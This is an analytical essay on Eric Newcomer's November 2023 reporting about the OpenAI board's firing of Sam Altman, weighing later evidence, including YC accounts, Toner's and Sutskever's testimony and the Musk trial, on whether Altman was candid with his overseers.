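# Eric Newcomer's November 2023 reporting on Sam Altman's candor and the OpenAI board

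## What Newcomer wrote during the crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason the directors gave in public was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The journalist Eric Newcomer published a newsletter post about the firing that day and a longer one over the weekend, while investors and many employees were pressing for Altman's return. He reported that Altman had left an earlier job, running the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), on worse terms than the public knew, and that some OpenAI directors thought Altman was dishonest. He also asked his readers to give the board time, but Altman was back within five days of being fired.

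Newcomer was the first employee of the technology news site The Information, then covered startups and venture capital for Bloomberg for six years. In 2020 he left to found Newcomer, a newsletter on the same beat. In his launch post, he wrote that the press had turned so negative on Silicon Valley that there was room for "contrarian optimism". His business depends on the investors and founders he writes about, who buy his subscriptions and attend his conferences. Telling them to side with the directors against a very popular chief executive carried some commercial risk.

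### The nonprofit and its board

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded it in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Four years later it needed billions of dollars for computing power and created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) set out the terms when it announced the change. Investors' returns had a ceiling, 100 times the stake for the first round, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission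 might conflict. (OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company in October 2025 with a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

Altman had used this arrangement to reassure Congress when he appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). OpenAI's *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* places the for-profit operations under a subsidiary "fully controlled" by the nonprofit.

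OpenAI's board had six members that November, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired it. The other four removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid" with them, which had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair but was to keep his job; he resigned within hours, as *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that day.

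In the second half of the board's sentence, the directors complained that they could not do their own job. This charge is narrower than fraud and harder to prove with a single document, and it matters for everything Newcomer went on to write.

### The post of 17 November

Newcomer heard the news on a plane to New York, flying home from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a conference he co-hosts in San Francisco. He wrote and messaged sources during the flight, and asked readers for tips. Much of what he sent out was the board's own announcement, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet told the full story in public.

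Newcomer had seen Altman two days earlier, when Altman came to the conference's speaker dinner on Wednesday night, "well-dressed" and apparently "in good spirits". Newcomer gave him a quick account of some of the panels, but they didn't talk much. In *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2*, Newcomer (2023) called it a brief appearance and passed on an overheard remark in which one startup chief executive half-compared Altman to Taylor Swift. Newcomer's access to Altman that week was limited, but it gave him a detail about Altman's clothes and mood that Robison's news story repeated the same afternoon.

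He had better connections to people around the board. Two former OpenAI directors, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took part in the November conference. D'Angelo had spoken at the first conference in March, according to Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*, but dropped out of the second at the last minute. Newcomer mentioned the withdrawal without drawing any conclusion from it. These connections don't identify a source, but they make it believable that he could reach people who knew what the directors thought.

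The part of the post that stayed relevant was about YC. "This isn't Altman's first awkward departure," Newcomer wrote, and reprinted a passage from a story he had published in June 2021. The passage followed Altman's titles at the accelerator from president to chairman to adviser to no affiliation, changes that the business press had barely covered. Newcomer had found the last change in a January 2020 Wikipedia edit and traced the edit to YC's director of communications, who told him on the record that the adviser role had never come about. He suspected that YC had hidden "a real schism". The 2023 post added one sentence of new reporting: a source had told him that Altman "was asked to leave YC because he was too absentee".

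The old passage is better sourced than the new sentence. It draws on YC's announcements and a named spokeswoman, and it establishes that a planned role lapsed quietly. The new sentence relies on one unnamed person who spoke within hours of the firing, when anyone with an old grievance against Altman had a reason to talk, and it leaves out who did the asking. Even if true, it is a complaint about attendance, and someone can neglect a job without lying. Readers who took the post as support for the board's charge of poor candor were making an inference that Newcomer had not made.

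### "Give OpenAI's Board Some Time"

Newcomer almost certainly published the longer post on Sunday 19 November. In it, he dates the firing to "Friday" and the first hopes of Altman's reinstatement to "yesterday". Werdmuller (2023) linked to it on Monday in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, a blog entry that borrowed Newcomer's title, and noted that Newcomer's post predated the news that Altman was moving to Microsoft.

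By then the board seemed to have lost. OpenAI employees were posting heart emojis for Altman, dozens of people had visited his house, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, was reportedly working with the investment firms Tiger Global and Thrive Capital to reinstate him. Newcomer opened *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* with these events and argued that the directors should not give in just to end the pressure.

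Newcomer argued that a nonprofit board that answers to a public mission should behave differently from the "traditional toady board" of a for-profit company. The point of having such a board is that it can "act in a way that frustrates the company's investors", so investors' anger didn't show that anything had gone wrong. Altman had also cited the nonprofit whenever he wanted people to trust OpenAI, and Newcomer quoted him telling Congress that a nonprofit governed the company. It was therefore late to object when the nonprofit used its authority.

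OpenAI's 2019 terms support this almost word for word, but they establish only that the directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive. A board can use that authority for bad reasons or on a misreading of the facts, so the case also needed an account of what had gone wrong.

Newcomer's sources told him that some directors "genuinely felt Altman was dishonest and unreliable in his communications with them", and that some believed they "couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman was saying". "Dishonest" goes further than the official statement's "not consistently candid", which could describe a chief executive who forgets to mention things. The sources' account also explains why a loss of trust might have been enough reason by itself to fire him. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so they can do little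 to oversee it once they stop believing him. Newcomer thought that if very powerful AI might threaten human existence, as Sutskever seemed to fear, any breakdown in trust at the top became more dangerous.

Newcomer then widened the charge, writing that the directors were "not the first people to question Altman's integrity", only the first to do it in public. He pointed to Altman's exit from YC, the decision of Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI and start a rival, and Musk's split with Altman. This is the weakest part of the post. The YC material concerns distraction, side investments and a taste for expansion. On Anthropic, Newcomer mostly asked what or who had worried that team so much, and he gave Musk one sentence. Three fractious partings are a reason to look harder at someone, but they fall well short of showing dishonesty. Within days, the broader claim did get support from Geoffrey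 Irving, whom Newcomer had not cited. Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman "lied to me on various occasions", but added that Altman had always been nice to him. Michael Tsai (2023) included Irving's statement on 22 November in *Archive for November 17, 2023*, a running collection of reports and comment on the firing.

Newcomer wrote that the directors had "bungled the public communication", had put forward no very specific grievances and needed to explain themselves better. He feared that Altman might leave with the staff and start again elsewhere. The board would then be left with a gutted nonprofit and Altman would have more unilateral power over AI than before, which would set back any attempt to govern AI companies through unusual structures.

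Newcomer argued for delay. He wrote that outsiders didn't know enough to push the board into a hasty decision, and that people should think "for more than a weekend" about who ought to lead a company that might build AGI. A supporter of Altman could have agreed with that. But in his closing line, Newcomer also asked for time for the board and Altman's critics to describe a future for OpenAI "without putting Altman back in charge". This favored a particular outcome, which was in tension with his plea to wait for the facts.

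### What he knew and what he thought

Very little in the two posts comes from unnamed sources. Newcomer cited "sources", in the plural, for the directors' belief that Altman was dishonest, and one source, in both posts, for the claim that someone asked Altman to leave YC. He never indicated whether the people describing the directors' views were directors themselves or had heard it second hand. He also wrote that some people were "more mixed" about Altman in private, and he repeated, as gossip, a "whispered narrative" among the sceptics that Altman had led a failed startup, won the favour of YC's founder Paul Graham and then benefited from YC's prestige.

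Most of the rest was already public. The board's statement, its membership and Altman's testimony to Congress were on record, and other outlets had reported that Altman had talked with the designer Jony Ive and the investor Masayoshi Son about a hardware company and had sought funding for a chip venture. Newcomer's interpretation was opinion, most clearly his statement that Altman seemed to have "an almost insatiable appetite to increase his own power and influence".

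Altman declined to comment, so the post contains no answer to the charge of dishonesty. Newcomer also praised him as a talented recruiter and relationship builder, adored by many employees and investors and influential in Washington, who had taken OpenAI to a potential valuation of $86 billion even though investors' returns were capped. He granted that OpenAI's success had forced even private critics to admit that YC's prestige could not account for all of Altman's success. But he added that perhaps they had been "too quick to change their tune".

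Three of Newcomer's statements about the firing were specific enough to check against later evidence. In one, he wrote that he did not think the directors were relying on any "one single skeleton". This went against a weekend of speculation about hidden scandals, but it already had some support. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with the company's finances, safety or security in an internal memo that Axios obtained and Tsai excerpted. He blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, so the memo is a manager's account of what the board had told management.

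Newcomer also had the "sense" that the decision had been "stewing for a while". The board's reference to a deliberative review suggests the same, though a board accused of rashness would want to sound deliberate.

Newcomer also wrote that the remaining directors had gained power because Hoffman, Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink) and the former congressman Will Hurd had all left the board in 2023. Loeber had made the same point a day earlier in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which dates Hoffman's departure to January, Zilis's to March and Hurd's to July. The board shrank from nine members to six. Under a simple majority rule, four of six votes were enough to remove Altman, but four of nine would not have been. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. But four is also a majority of seven, so a seventh director would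 have had to persuade one of the four to change their vote.

Loeber also pointed out, as Newcomer had not, that D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI, and that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the same AI governance organisation. Loeber did not accuse anyone of acting on a conflict of interest, but a reader deciding how much patience the directors deserved would have wanted to know these facts.

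### The "coup" reading

Ron Conway, an early investor in many Silicon Valley companies, called Sam Altman's firing "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", when Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) collected this and similar reactions in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. The Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance thought Altman's firing was stranger than Jobs's, and compared it to Apple firing Jobs after the iPhone had become a record-breaking success. Brian Chesky of Airbnb and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt publicly praised Altman on the first day, and Schmidt called him a hero.

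At a staff meeting on the Friday Altman was fired, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He answered that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to reports that Tsai gathered.

The word "coup" was wrong about the directors' authority, since the four of them held the power they used, but it fits how they acted better. They fired Altman at a meeting without Brockman, their own chairman, and removed Brockman from the board at a separate meeting minutes later, according to Loeber. The blogger John Gruber had never heard of a board dismissing a chief executive behind its chairman's back. Newcomer himself wrote of "Friday's coup" in passing. The comparison with Apple is weaker in another respect, because Apple's directors sided against Jobs after disappointing sales and had a duty to make money for shareholders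 that OpenAI's directors did not have. The business analyst Ben Thompson, no admirer of the nonprofit structure, concluded on the Monday that OpenAI's board was "in fact doing its job".

A rival explanation that weekend, which Lichtenberg and Ivanova reported as the leading theory, was a clash between people who wanted to build and sell AI quickly and people who feared it. Newcomer's account overlapped with that one but emphasized the directors' trust in Altman. In his telling, directors who did not object to the pace of OpenAI's products could still have voted to fire Altman if they no longer believed him.

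Some independent technology writers welcomed *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, called it "the most nuanced and careful interpretation" of the weekend's drama that he had read so far. Werdmuller called it a "nuanced, intelligent take" and thought many people had been too quick to call the board stupid. He criticized the directors' public relations and called their execution "unstrategic", but suspected that "there was something more at play". Neither writer added reporting of his own or spoke for the investors and employees who were pressuring the directors.

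## Altman's earlier breaks with Y Combinator, Anthropic's founders and Musk

Newcomer knew more about Altman's exit from Y Combinator than about the other two breaks he cited. YC invests in very young startups and coaches them for three months. In 2014 two of its founders, the married couple Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, asked Altman to take over from Graham as president. Altman's startup had been in YC's first class. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and split his time between the two organizations until 2019.

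### The June 2021 post

The YC item in Newcomer's roundup *Odds and Ends* starts with a TechCrunch report that YC had removed two founders from its private forum after they discussed the forum's contents in public. Newcomer doubted that this culture of secrecy would hurt YC, and he offered Altman's departure as an example of how well YC kept its quarrels private.

On 8 March 2019 YC announced that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". He had handed his operational duties to other partners to spend more time on OpenAI but would still share responsibility for YC's long-term success, according to the passage quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported the chairmanship for Reuters the same day. On 20 May Altman (2019) wrote on YC's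 blog that Geoff Ralston, a longtime partner, was taking over as president. Altman added that he would "of course" remain an adviser. Newcomer read this as YC's way of admitting that Altman would not be chairman after all.

Newcomer placed both announcements in March, but they were about ten weeks apart, so the reversal was slower than his account suggests. The YC email he quoted further down gives the right month. Connie Loizos of TechCrunch mentioned the reversal at the time, though Newcomer complained in a footnote that she "kind of buried the tidbit".

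Altman never became an adviser to YC either. Newcomer traced the Wikipedia edit to YC by searching for the username of the editor, Opazazzyzen, who had cited no source. The search led him to an Instagram account belonging to Lindsay Amos, YC's director of communications. She told him by email that there had been "every intention" of making Altman an adviser, but "the plans never moved forward", and that she had edited Wikipedia and the company database Crunchbase to clear up confusion. Her explanation did not cover the chairmanship, which YC had publicly announced.

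Newcomer called YC's conduct "strange, some might say duplicitous". He complained that YC had not been open about its own "most sensitive personnel change" while Graham and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the YC-backed company Coinbase, were attacking the press. He hardly treated Altman as an author of the messages, though Altman had signed the one in May.

Newcomer admitted in the footnotes that he did not have the full story of the tension between Altman and the partners. He knew that Altman had wanted to take YC to China despite some resistance, that the increasing time Altman spent at OpenAI annoyed some partners, and that Altman had become the public face of a firm that "truly runs as a partnership". One source thought that YC had made his exit gradual partly to reassure its limited partners, the outside investors in its funds. Newcomer also cautioned that the founders' "longstanding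 support for Altman" complicated any claim of a falling out.

When Newcomer reprinted the passage on the day of Altman's firing, he left out the footnotes and the paragraph about YC's attitude to the public. His post about Altman's dismissal for a lack of candor therefore showed readers a series of titles that had not come true, without the lines that blamed YC.

### Why Altman left

Altman's absence is the only complaint that appears in all three of Newcomer's posts. In 2021 it was one irritant among several. In the post of 17 November 2023, the source who said that someone had asked Altman to leave gave it as the only reason. Two days later Newcomer listed it beside the China plan, Altman's prominence and a new item, that Altman "invested aggressively alongside the accelerator". He did not say whether Altman had kept those investments from his partners. A president who buys stakes in the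 startups he oversees has a conflict of interest, but he lacks candor only if he conceals it.

The Washington Post soon strengthened the claim that Altman had not simply chosen to leave Y Combinator. Elizabeth Dwoskin and Nitasha Tiku reported that Graham flew from Britain to San Francisco "to give his protégé the boot", according to a sentence reproduced by LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. They had three sources, compared with Newcomer's one. In *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, Al-Sibai quoted one of those sources on a "school of loose management" devoted to "what's in it for me". This was harsh criticism of Altman as a manager, but for selfishness rather than a lack of candor.

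The Wall Street Journal's account also began with the hours Altman spent at OpenAI. It said longtime YC partners lost faith in him as a leader, and the firm's leaders asked him to resign. But Graham told the Journal that his wife had made the decision: "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me." He added that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed at once.

The Journal also reported that Altman himself proposed the chairmanship and announced it on YC's website before the partners had agreed to it. If so, Newcomer was partly wrong in 2021 about whom to blame, and the announcement is the closest thing in the YC story to a false statement by Altman, because it would have misled the public about his standing with his colleagues. Still, YC's spokeswoman had a chance to tell Newcomer this two years later and told him only about the adviser role.

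Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, came out in May 2025. Hagey is a Journal reporter, so her account and the newspaper's are not fully independent, but she had access to Altman and many people around him. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a review of Hagey's book and one by Karen Hao, reports that Livingston fired Altman. It also includes two details from Hagey that Newcomer did not have: Altman had used YC equity to help recruit people to OpenAI, which some partners saw as a possible conflict of interest, and the YC board that was supposed to oversee him did not function.

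YC had no working board, which weakens the comparison with OpenAI. The founders and Altman's fellow partners were responsible for overseeing him, and they did so informally.

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Hagey reports that Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time Altman was giving OpenAI, and that she did not speak to him for years afterward. People at YC knew about OpenAI itself. In 2016, Altman's *YC Changes* named it as one of four groups that YC was supporting through its research arm. Livingston had also photographed his calendar for 1 April 2015 because it showed meetings with Musk, Tim Cook of Apple and Larry Page of Google on a single day. Altman thinks those meetings were part of setting up OpenAI.

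Livingston knew about the project, so her surprise must have been about how much time Altman spent on it. If he let her believe that he was mostly running YC when he wasn't, he withheld something she needed to know, which would be a lack of candor in the ordinary sense. But his time at OpenAI may have increased gradually over several years without anyone asking him to account for it. Neither review of Hagey's book mentions Livingston asking Altman about it and getting a false answer.

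### Fired, or told to choose

In 2024 Graham denied on X that YC had fired Altman. He wrote that he and Livingston had only wanted Altman to choose between running YC and running OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI.

Graham's version fits more of the other reporting than it first seems to. Telling someone to give up his other job or leave this one is an ultimatum, and if he leaves without a fight, his friends can call it a choice while colleagues who wanted him gone call it a firing. Altman did have a way to stay, which people who get fired usually don't. But Graham's version doesn't fit the Journal's plain statement that YC's leaders asked Altman to resign, or the Post's account of a special trip to remove him. It also doesn't explain why two announced roles fell through if the decision was amicable.

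Graham was there and speaks under his own name, but he is also Altman's mentor and picked him for the job. The Post's sources and Newcomer's are anonymous, and some may have held grudges. Livingston could say more than anyone, and she had a good opportunity in December 2024, when she interviewed Altman on The Social Radars, the podcast she hosts with her YC colleague Carolynn Levy. The conversation was affectionate. Altman thanked her for "the nicest note" during the week of the firing, and after he had gone she said he had "always been remarkable". But the hosts moved from his fondest memories of YC straight to OpenAI without asking how he had left YC.

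Nobody seriously disputes that Altman's work at OpenAI had become incompatible with running YC, that Livingston forced the issue, and that he gave way quickly. People still disagree about whether he could really have stayed, what part Graham played, whether the other grievances mattered much, and who was responsible for the chairman announcement.

An unnamed YC partner whom Hagey quotes in Altman's defense called him moral but "conflict avoidant", and said that he sometimes "moves so quickly that he breaks trust". Altman similarly described himself to Livingston as "anti-confrontation". A person like that can leave colleagues to discover unwelcome news for themselves without ever telling an outright lie, which would still be a problem for directors who depend on him for information. YC is a limited precedent, because on the public evidence the break was mainly a fight over Altman's attention,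 though there is some reason to think he was less than open about it.

### Anthropic's founders

Newcomer had asked what, or who, worried Anthropic's founders so much that they left OpenAI around the end of 2020. The New York Times published a partial answer within days, and Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage on 22 November. According to three people familiar with the attempt, a senior scientist and other researchers had gone to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out, and they left to form Anthropic only after that failed. The passage doesn't name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, who became Anthropic's chief executive.

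This was better evidence than Newcomer had. He could only say that Altman was "certainly at the center of that decision", and researchers can quit over a company's strategy without thinking badly of its chief executive. Going to the directors first means that Anthropic's founders thought replacing Altman might solve the problem. But it doesn't show what they said to the board. They could have argued that Altman was moving too fast or that nobody could rely on what he said, and only the second complaint would resemble the board's 2023 statement.

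Most accounts of the Anthropic founders' departure emphasize safety and direction. Newcomer wrote that the founders were troubled by OpenAI's "approach" and wanted a company more focused on safety. The Economist, drawing on Hagey and Hao, reports that people called the episode "the divorce" and that Altman had alienated safety researchers. People can make that kind of complaint without accusing anyone of lying, as Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, did when he left for Anthropic in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products".

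Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same day as Hagey's book, contains a more personal charge. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, relates that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy, described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". To gaslight someone is to make them doubt what they saw or remember, usually by denying it, so the accusation concerns honesty as well as temperament. It is secondhand, though, and comes from two people who went on to run a competitor. OpenAI kept its distance from Hao while she worked on the book.

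The founding of Anthropic is a reason to doubt that its founders' quarrel with Altman was only about policy. If they had objected only to the speed of AI development, starting another company to build the same kind of system would have been an odd response. It makes more sense if they thought the work should go ahead under people they trusted, though they may simply have believed that they would be more careful. Of Newcomer's three cases, this one looks most like what happened in 2023, because colleagues went to the board about Altman and at least some of them seem to have doubted his honesty.

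### Musk, control and money

Musk's break with Altman has produced far more sworn testimony than the other two. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he and Altman both wanted to be its chief executive. Publishers Weekly's review of Hagey's book *The Optimist* describes an "attempted takeover" by Musk that Altman outmaneuvered. Musk left the board in 2018 and stopped funding the organization.

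OpenAI needed the money badly. Altman told Livingston on the podcast that early fundraising had been "shockingly hard" and that the founders had underestimated the cost of their work by a factor of perhaps a hundred. He said they would have chosen a different structure if they had known.

Musk came to see OpenAI's turn to outside investors as a betrayal. He sued in 2024, when he already had his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back and of enriching themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages for charity, the unwinding of the for-profit structure and Altman's removal from the board. He also tied his complaint to Altman's 2023 firing, saying the directors had noticed the same deceptive conduct.

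Altman and OpenAI answered that they had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have the company to himself. At the Musk trial, Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He also said he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and put the company in a very difficult place.

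On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

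The verdict therefore doesn't clear Altman of deceiving Musk, and it doesn't support the accusation either. A late claim can be a true one.

Musk's break with Altman is the weakest of the three as evidence about Altman's truthfulness. Musk sat on OpenAI's board until 2018, so Altman owed him candor during those years, and the charge that Altman misled him is at least relevant to Altman's candor with the board. But both men wanted the same job, and Musk left and stopped funding OpenAI. That would have been enough to end the friendship even if both had been completely honest.

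### Loopt

Altman's first company, Loopt, is a better precedent for the OpenAI board's complaint. Newcomer mentioned it only in passing, as the "failed startup" in the gossip of Altman's sceptics. Loopt made a location-sharing app, and Altman ran it until its sale for $43 million in 2012. Hagey reports that much of its senior management complained to Loopt's board that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true", as Transformer recounts, and that a dozen senior people later asked for a new chief executive. The Economist says the complaint was that Altman pursued his own ideas without telling colleagues.

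These complaints are about Altman's honesty, and employees took them to the people who could remove him. They were published long after the events and came from former colleagues who had lost the dispute. Loopt's managers tried twice to have Altman replaced, and his financial backers supported him both times.

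## What directors and executives later said about Altman's candor

OpenAI's directors, like Loopt's, heard complaints about Altman from people who worked under him, but the four who fired him gave the public no examples in November 2023. Helen Toner first described some at length six months later, in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She later covered much of the same material in a sworn video deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Toner, Tasha McCauley, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever gave depositions in 2025, according to TechYes (2026). Jurors at the Musk trial watched the three women's recordings on 6 and 7 May 2026, and Sutskever and Altman testified the following week.

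*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner accusing Altman of "withholding information" and "in some cases outright lying to the board". A chief executive may leave something out because he is busy or thinks it unimportant, but he lies only if he knows that what he says is false. Two of Toner's four examples are about things Altman did not tell the board: the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The other two are about things she believes he misstated, concerning safety procedures and her board seat. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

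### What Altman did not tell the directors

Toner gave two accounts of how she learned about ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, and Altman did not tell her in either one. In the first, she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In her deposition, she said she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to a Business Insider report that appears in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

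Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied to Toner that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project. The model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. Altman may not have thought he was launching a major product, which would help explain why he didn't tell the board. But Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that "the entire board" had complained about not being told. After that, Altman knew the directors expected to hear about launches, so it was harder for him to explain later failures to tell them as accidental. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

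The Startup Fund is a more serious omission. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book. Toner complained that he hadn't told the board while "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know about it to judge how independent he was.

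Musk's lawyer raised a similar omission at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest through another company. When the lawyer also attacked OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested, Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

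Toner also learned after GPT-4's release that Microsoft had put out a version of the model without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee the two companies had set up to review risky models before release. Hagey describes the episode as a test in India that Altman failed to mention to the directors. The omission counts against Altman only if he knew about the test when he briefed them. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner testified, according to Local News Matters (2026).

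Zilis also worried about a proposed deal to buy power from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Greg Brockman had invested. She listed it among the incidents that made her doubt Altman's candor, though both men had disclosed their stakes to the board and did not vote on the deal. She may have been right that it was a strange bet for OpenAI, but it isn't an example of Altman hiding anything.

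### What he allegedly told them falsely

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details, but Hagey reported an example the following year. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found out that it had approved only one.

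This should be the easiest to check of the allegations about what Altman told the board, because it depends on whether the DSB approved the other two enhancements. Hagey relied on insiders who were not under oath. Toner testified under oath to a broader claim, that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Even if Hagey's numbers are right, Altman could have misunderstood what the DSB had decided, but he would still have given the directors bad information on a subject they were there to oversee.

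In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that led to a dispute over her board seat. The paper discussed criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and was more favorable to Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman told Toner he was concerned about the paper. Toner said he then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed.

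The Decoder gave an early account of how the directors came to believe this. Altman spoke to them one at a time about replacing Toner, and when they compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as wanting her out. The Wall Street Journal gave a milder account, in which Altman left one director with a misleading impression of another's opinion. Altman reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

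Sutskever's deposition helps Altman a little here. Sutskever, one of the four directors who later fired Altman, thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish such a paper. He discussed removing Toner with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it. If Altman told someone that a colleague wanted Toner gone, that may have been true of Sutskever, though this wouldn't excuse Altman if he made up someone else's opinion.

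Toner had a stake in this quarrel, since she stood to lose her seat. She also said that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when the quarrel took place in late October. Both sides were trying to change who ran OpenAI, and each thought the other was being underhanded. That makes it hard to judge anyone's honesty, though a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another has done something worse than lobbying.

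Toner said that for each incident, Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", such as that it was no big deal or that someone had misinterpreted him. But after years of this, all four directors decided they could no longer believe what he told them.

Toner's argument explains why the board had trouble producing a single damning example, and it is a reasonable way to think about a colleague. If they give you one wrong account of a meeting, you assume a mistake, but by the fifth you start checking everything. However, small incidents add up to a strong case only if they are reasonably independent. If the same unhappy colleague reported most of them, the directors had less evidence than the number of incidents suggests.

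### Sutskever's memo

Much of the directors' written evidence came from one colleague, Ilya Sutskever. In the autumn of 2023 he sent Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, and part of the record is public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He confirmed that he had held this view of Altman and had wanted the directors to fire him.

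Sutskever had already talked to the three independent directors about his concerns when they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Altman therefore had no chance to answer the memo before the directors acted on it.

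Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took Sutskever through the memo section by section, asking where he had got each claim and whether he had checked it. He usually answered that it came from Murati and that he had not checked it. He had not spoken to other people involved in the episodes, and when Eddy asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether the directors had done so.

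Some of the entries also have little to do with lying. In one, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which shows that Altman was indecisive, or perhaps cowardly. Sutskever did have direct knowledge of another episode, in which Altman told him and a colleague "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". He called this lying, but his own position in the company was at stake, so he would naturally have taken it badly.

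Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he did not retract the memo. During an exchange about one of the memo's safety claims, Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that at the trial on 11 May 2026 he again confirmed having written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and that this was reducing trust and productivity at the company. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

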